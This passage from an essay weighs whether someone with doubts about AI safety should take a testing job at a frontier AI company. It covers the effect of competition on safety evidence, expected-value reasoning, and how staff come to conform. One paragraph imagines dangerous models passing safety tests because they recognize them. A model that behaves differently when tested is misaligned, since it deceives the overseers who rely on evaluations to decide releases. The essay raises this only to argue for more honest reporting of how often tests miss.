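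The executives changed their timetable, but they didn't stop building more capable models. Evidence that required them to stop would cost the company far more. Carlsmith lists sharing evidence of danger and supporting the right kind of pause among the good things an AI company is well placed to do, but he is wary of plans that depend on Anthropic doing such things when they would seriously hurt its business. Competition may also weaken the effect of evidence. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI amended its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

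Critics go further and argue that better safety methods make a bad strategy easier to continue. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, advises against working at any leading AI company and argues that most of these companies' safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling" (building ever more powerful models). One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it to make models behave as people want, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Even a test for dangerous abilities can give engineers a score to raise.

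A test can also reassure people more than it should. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. All the safe ones pass a test, and so do half the dangerous ones, because they recognize the test. Of the 90 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 11 per cent. If executives believe the test misses only one dangerous model in twenty, they will expect 1 dangerous model among 81 that pass, or about 1.2 per cent. The test has nearly halved the risk that a released model is dangerous, but the executives think the remaining risk is about a ninth of its true size.

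The same mistake can affect a whole research plan. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz describes the companies' apparent plan as fixing the ordinary faults of current models and then having those models work out how to align their successors, which he calls no plan at all. Good results on faults that are easy to measure, such as those in Chen and colleagues' study, could make executives more confident about the second step without showing that it will work.

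The tester can reduce this danger if her reports give as much prominence to how often the test misses a dangerous model as to which models passed. Before she runs the test, she can ask her manager what the company will do if the model fails. If the answer is "delay the release", her work may influence the strategy. If the company would release the model whatever the result, the test may still help engineers fix the model, but it can't inform the release decision, and the company may use it to justify that decision.

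### Putting numbers on the choice

The complete-success test leaves out how likely each innovation is to succeed, so the tester needs to bring the odds back in before she chooses. She can multiply the chance that an innovation succeeds by the share of her concern it would then remove. The numbers here are invented, and suit someone who has doubts about both her methods and her job:

| What she attempts | Chance of success | Share of concern removed | Expected reduction |
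|---|---|---|---|
| Content innovation | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Role innovation, if it is very hard | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Role innovation, if it is a little easier | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Role innovation is the better choice if its chance of success is above 8 per cent, where both kinds are worth 4 per cent. But hardly anyone can tell a 5 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance of changing the purpose of a job they haven't started. The calculation is more useful for identifying what she needs to find out, such as whether anyone in that job has ever delayed a release.

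She may be able to try both. A tester who first invents a better test will have earned some credit with her managers, and might then have a 10 per cent chance of changing the job's purpose instead of 5 per cent. If role innovation removes half of whatever concern is left after content innovation, this second step adds 3.3 per cent on average, bringing the total to 7.3 per cent, more than she would get from either attempt alone. 80,000 Hours similarly says in its main guide to these jobs that criticism is usually far more powerful when it comes from a high performer.

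But she may not have time to do both. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 for AI that far exceeds human abilities, if nothing slows development. Other forecasters expect it much later. If there is an even chance that the second step comes too late to matter, it adds only about 1.7 per cent. She might also lose interest in role innovation while earning the credit she needs for it.

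The sum also leaves out any harm the job does. If her work helps the company build dangerous systems sooner, adding 3 per cent to her concern, content innovation is worth only 1 per cent overall, and the harder version of role innovation leaves things slightly worse. She can't dismiss this harm by assuming someone else would do the same work. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that a company's offer is some reason to think she would do the job better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful.

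The sum also leaves out what she could do elsewhere. A job at a government institute with a 3 per cent chance of removing half her concern would be worth 1.5 per cent, more than the 1 per cent left from content innovation after subtracting the harm. Failure may also set her back, since a clumsy attempt to change the job's purpose can lose her the trust she would have needed for a better test.

If her doubt is about strategy, she can't assume that role innovation would remove half of it. Unless the new role would include a say in the strategy, the share removed is close to zero, so a higher chance of success makes almost no difference.

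### How the job may change the person

A sceptic usually hopes to change the job and stay the same herself, which Nicholson called determination. But the work is likely to be new to her, and a research job may let her choose many of her methods. Nicholson's theory predicts exploration in a job with high novelty and high discretion, meaning that the person changes as well as the job. Her strong wish for control may not keep her from changing, because the student nurses and new hires who most wanted control also changed themselves more.

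People who advise on these jobs expect the same thing. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, says that people become more like those they work with. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* covers the same point under the heading "You Will Be Assimilated". Neither source includes measurements, so this is experienced opinion, though it agrees with what Schein saw in his graduates.

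A change of mind may be a good thing. Before she joined, the tester knew the company through its announcements and its critics. Inside, she can read unpublished results, see how executives respond to bad news, and discover that a rule she had thought empty has delayed several projects. If she promised not to move closer to her colleagues' views, she would be refusing to learn. Carlsmith declined to make that promise about his own views and those of Anthropic's staff, because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions in advance.

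But she would also have a salary and friends at the company, and probably shares in it. 80,000 Hours warns that people who think a company takes the risks too lightly may come to do the same, partly for social reasons. It thinks a complete reversal is unlikely at companies whose staff are already somewhat concerned about the risks.

Conformity may even make her more worried. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the competitive culture of the leading companies and of San Francisco's AI scene amplifies any concern about AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz writes that staff were badly alarmed by the autumn of 2026, partly because of the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. Some of that alarm was a reasonable response to the attack, and some may have spread from colleague to colleague. So neither growing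 calmer nor growing more frightened proves whether she has conformed.

Before she starts, she can write down predictions as well as opinions, to help her tell the difference later. For example, she might predict that within a year the company will release a model that its own testers say they can't vouch for. If that doesn't happen and she becomes less worried, she has probably learned something. If she becomes less worried even though it did happen, she should be suspicious of the change.

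She can also check whether her views have changed on subjects she has learned nothing about. A tester who has spent a year working on hacking has good reason to revise her view of the company's security. If she has also come to approve of its lobbying without reading any of the bills, that change more likely came from her colleagues than from evidence.

It helps if the hire explains her new view to somebody with no stake in the company. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of opinions about AI. He had also published many of his own opinions before he joined, so others can compare them with what he writes later. Confidentiality limits what an outsider can check, because the most persuasive facts may be ones the hire can't repeat. Todd suggests giving close friends a written commitment about what she will do if certain things happen. This could work even when the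 details are secret, because a friend can ask whether the condition has been met without hearing them.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking shares in the company when he might one day conclude from his own evaluation that further training or deployment was unsafe. Carlsmith had said that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value, but admitted that some risk of bias would remain. A tester who can get more of her pay in salary and less in shares would remove part of that risk, and would be easier to believe if she reported that a model was safe.

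### Whether a sceptic should take the job

In its main guide, which it substantially revised in August 2024, 80,000 Hours answers "it's complicated". It thinks some jobs aimed directly at safety, security and governance are among the best available for reducing the risk, even at a company that is making the overall situation more dangerous. It advises people to avoid most other jobs there unless they trust the leaders enough to want the company to succeed. The advice draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours regards as experts. 80,000 Hours also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers should know about this connection, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

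The practical case for joining is strongest for people who want to improve methods. Employees may have better models, more computing power and more knowledgeable colleagues than researchers elsewhere. Todd adds that they are well placed to get their ideas into the product, since a safety technique does little good if nobody works out the details of using it. He accepts that safety research sometimes speeds up AI, but thinks rapid development without such research would be worse.

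Another argument applies even to companies that a sceptic thinks are reckless. A handful of concerned employees might get such a company to adopt the first few easy precautions, which could reduce the risk a lot even if the company did far less than it should. Todd thinks taking such a job is worth considering for a very unusual kind of person. He says most people can't keep working for a company whose mission they reject, and those who try tend to last only a couple of years. He notes that, with few exceptions, OpenAI's most safety-conscious staff had left.

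The critics think the jobs offer much less than this. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that nobody joining now will have enough influence to slow a company down. She would have to win a senior position without adopting the company's outlook, push against its financial interests, and survive the reaction. The post also argues that employees who plan to raise the alarm are unlikely to achieve much. Companies may show their most sensitive information only to senior staff, an employee can usually blow the whistle only once, and evidence that seems obvious to her may not convince outsiders. These are good objections to joining in order to change strategy, but weaker objections to joining in order to build a better test, unless the test mainly helps the company go faster.

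Much of this disagreement comes from different views of what is possible. In Todd's view, people who think alignment research almost certainly won't work tend to believe that only an indefinite pause would help, so they see little point in joining. Those who expect that humanity will probably get through, and want to improve the odds, are much keener on these jobs. The two groups would fill in the complete-success table differently, because someone who thinks no test will ever be good enough also thinks content innovation can't succeed.

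Carlsmith believes that a wiser world wouldn't yet allow any company, including Anthropic, to pursue this technology, but he went to work at Anthropic. Many people find this contradictory. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought his post read like a complete case for turning the job down. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently. Carlsmith grants that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing. But he thinks the good a particular job does can outweigh this effect, and that Anthropic probably does more good than harm anyway.

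His choice is easier to defend if we separate his doubts. He took the job mainly because he thought the work was worth doing and that he could do it well, not because he thought designing Claude's character would make the race to build such systems safe. He also said he would leave if he concluded that joining was a mistake. The commenter's better objection was that he might do more good by working toward an international treaty, which would directly address his doubt about strategy.

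The latest advice is more urgent. In October 2026, 80,000 Hours told AI company staff to reassess whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement or stop it going disastrously wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't. On its page for these employees, it warns that their influence "may disappear soon". Jurkovic wants them to give outside evaluators as much access and staff time as the evaluators need, so that others can establish how dangerous the systems are and how a pause could work. If these forecasts are right, the guide's argument that a junior employee gains valuable skills and contacts for later is weaker, because the employee may have little time to use them.

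Doubt about a safety job's methods is therefore a good reason to take it, provided the work reduces more risk than it adds. If a tester doubts the job's purpose or authority, the best time to act is before she accepts, when she can ask who receives her results, whether they arrive before the decision, and what happened the last time a model failed. If the manager can't think of a time when a result changed anything, the tester should assume role innovation would be hard.

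If her doubt is about strategy, she shouldn't take the job in the hope of changing the company from within. 80,000 Hours likewise treats influence over a company's culture or decisions as a possible bonus, not a main reason to join. She should assume the company will carry on with the plans she objects to, and ask whether the job's ordinary work would still do more good than harm, and more good than she could do elsewhere. For a few people with rare skills and a well-chosen role, it might. Others would do better working for an outside evaluator or on laws and agreements that could change what all the companies do.
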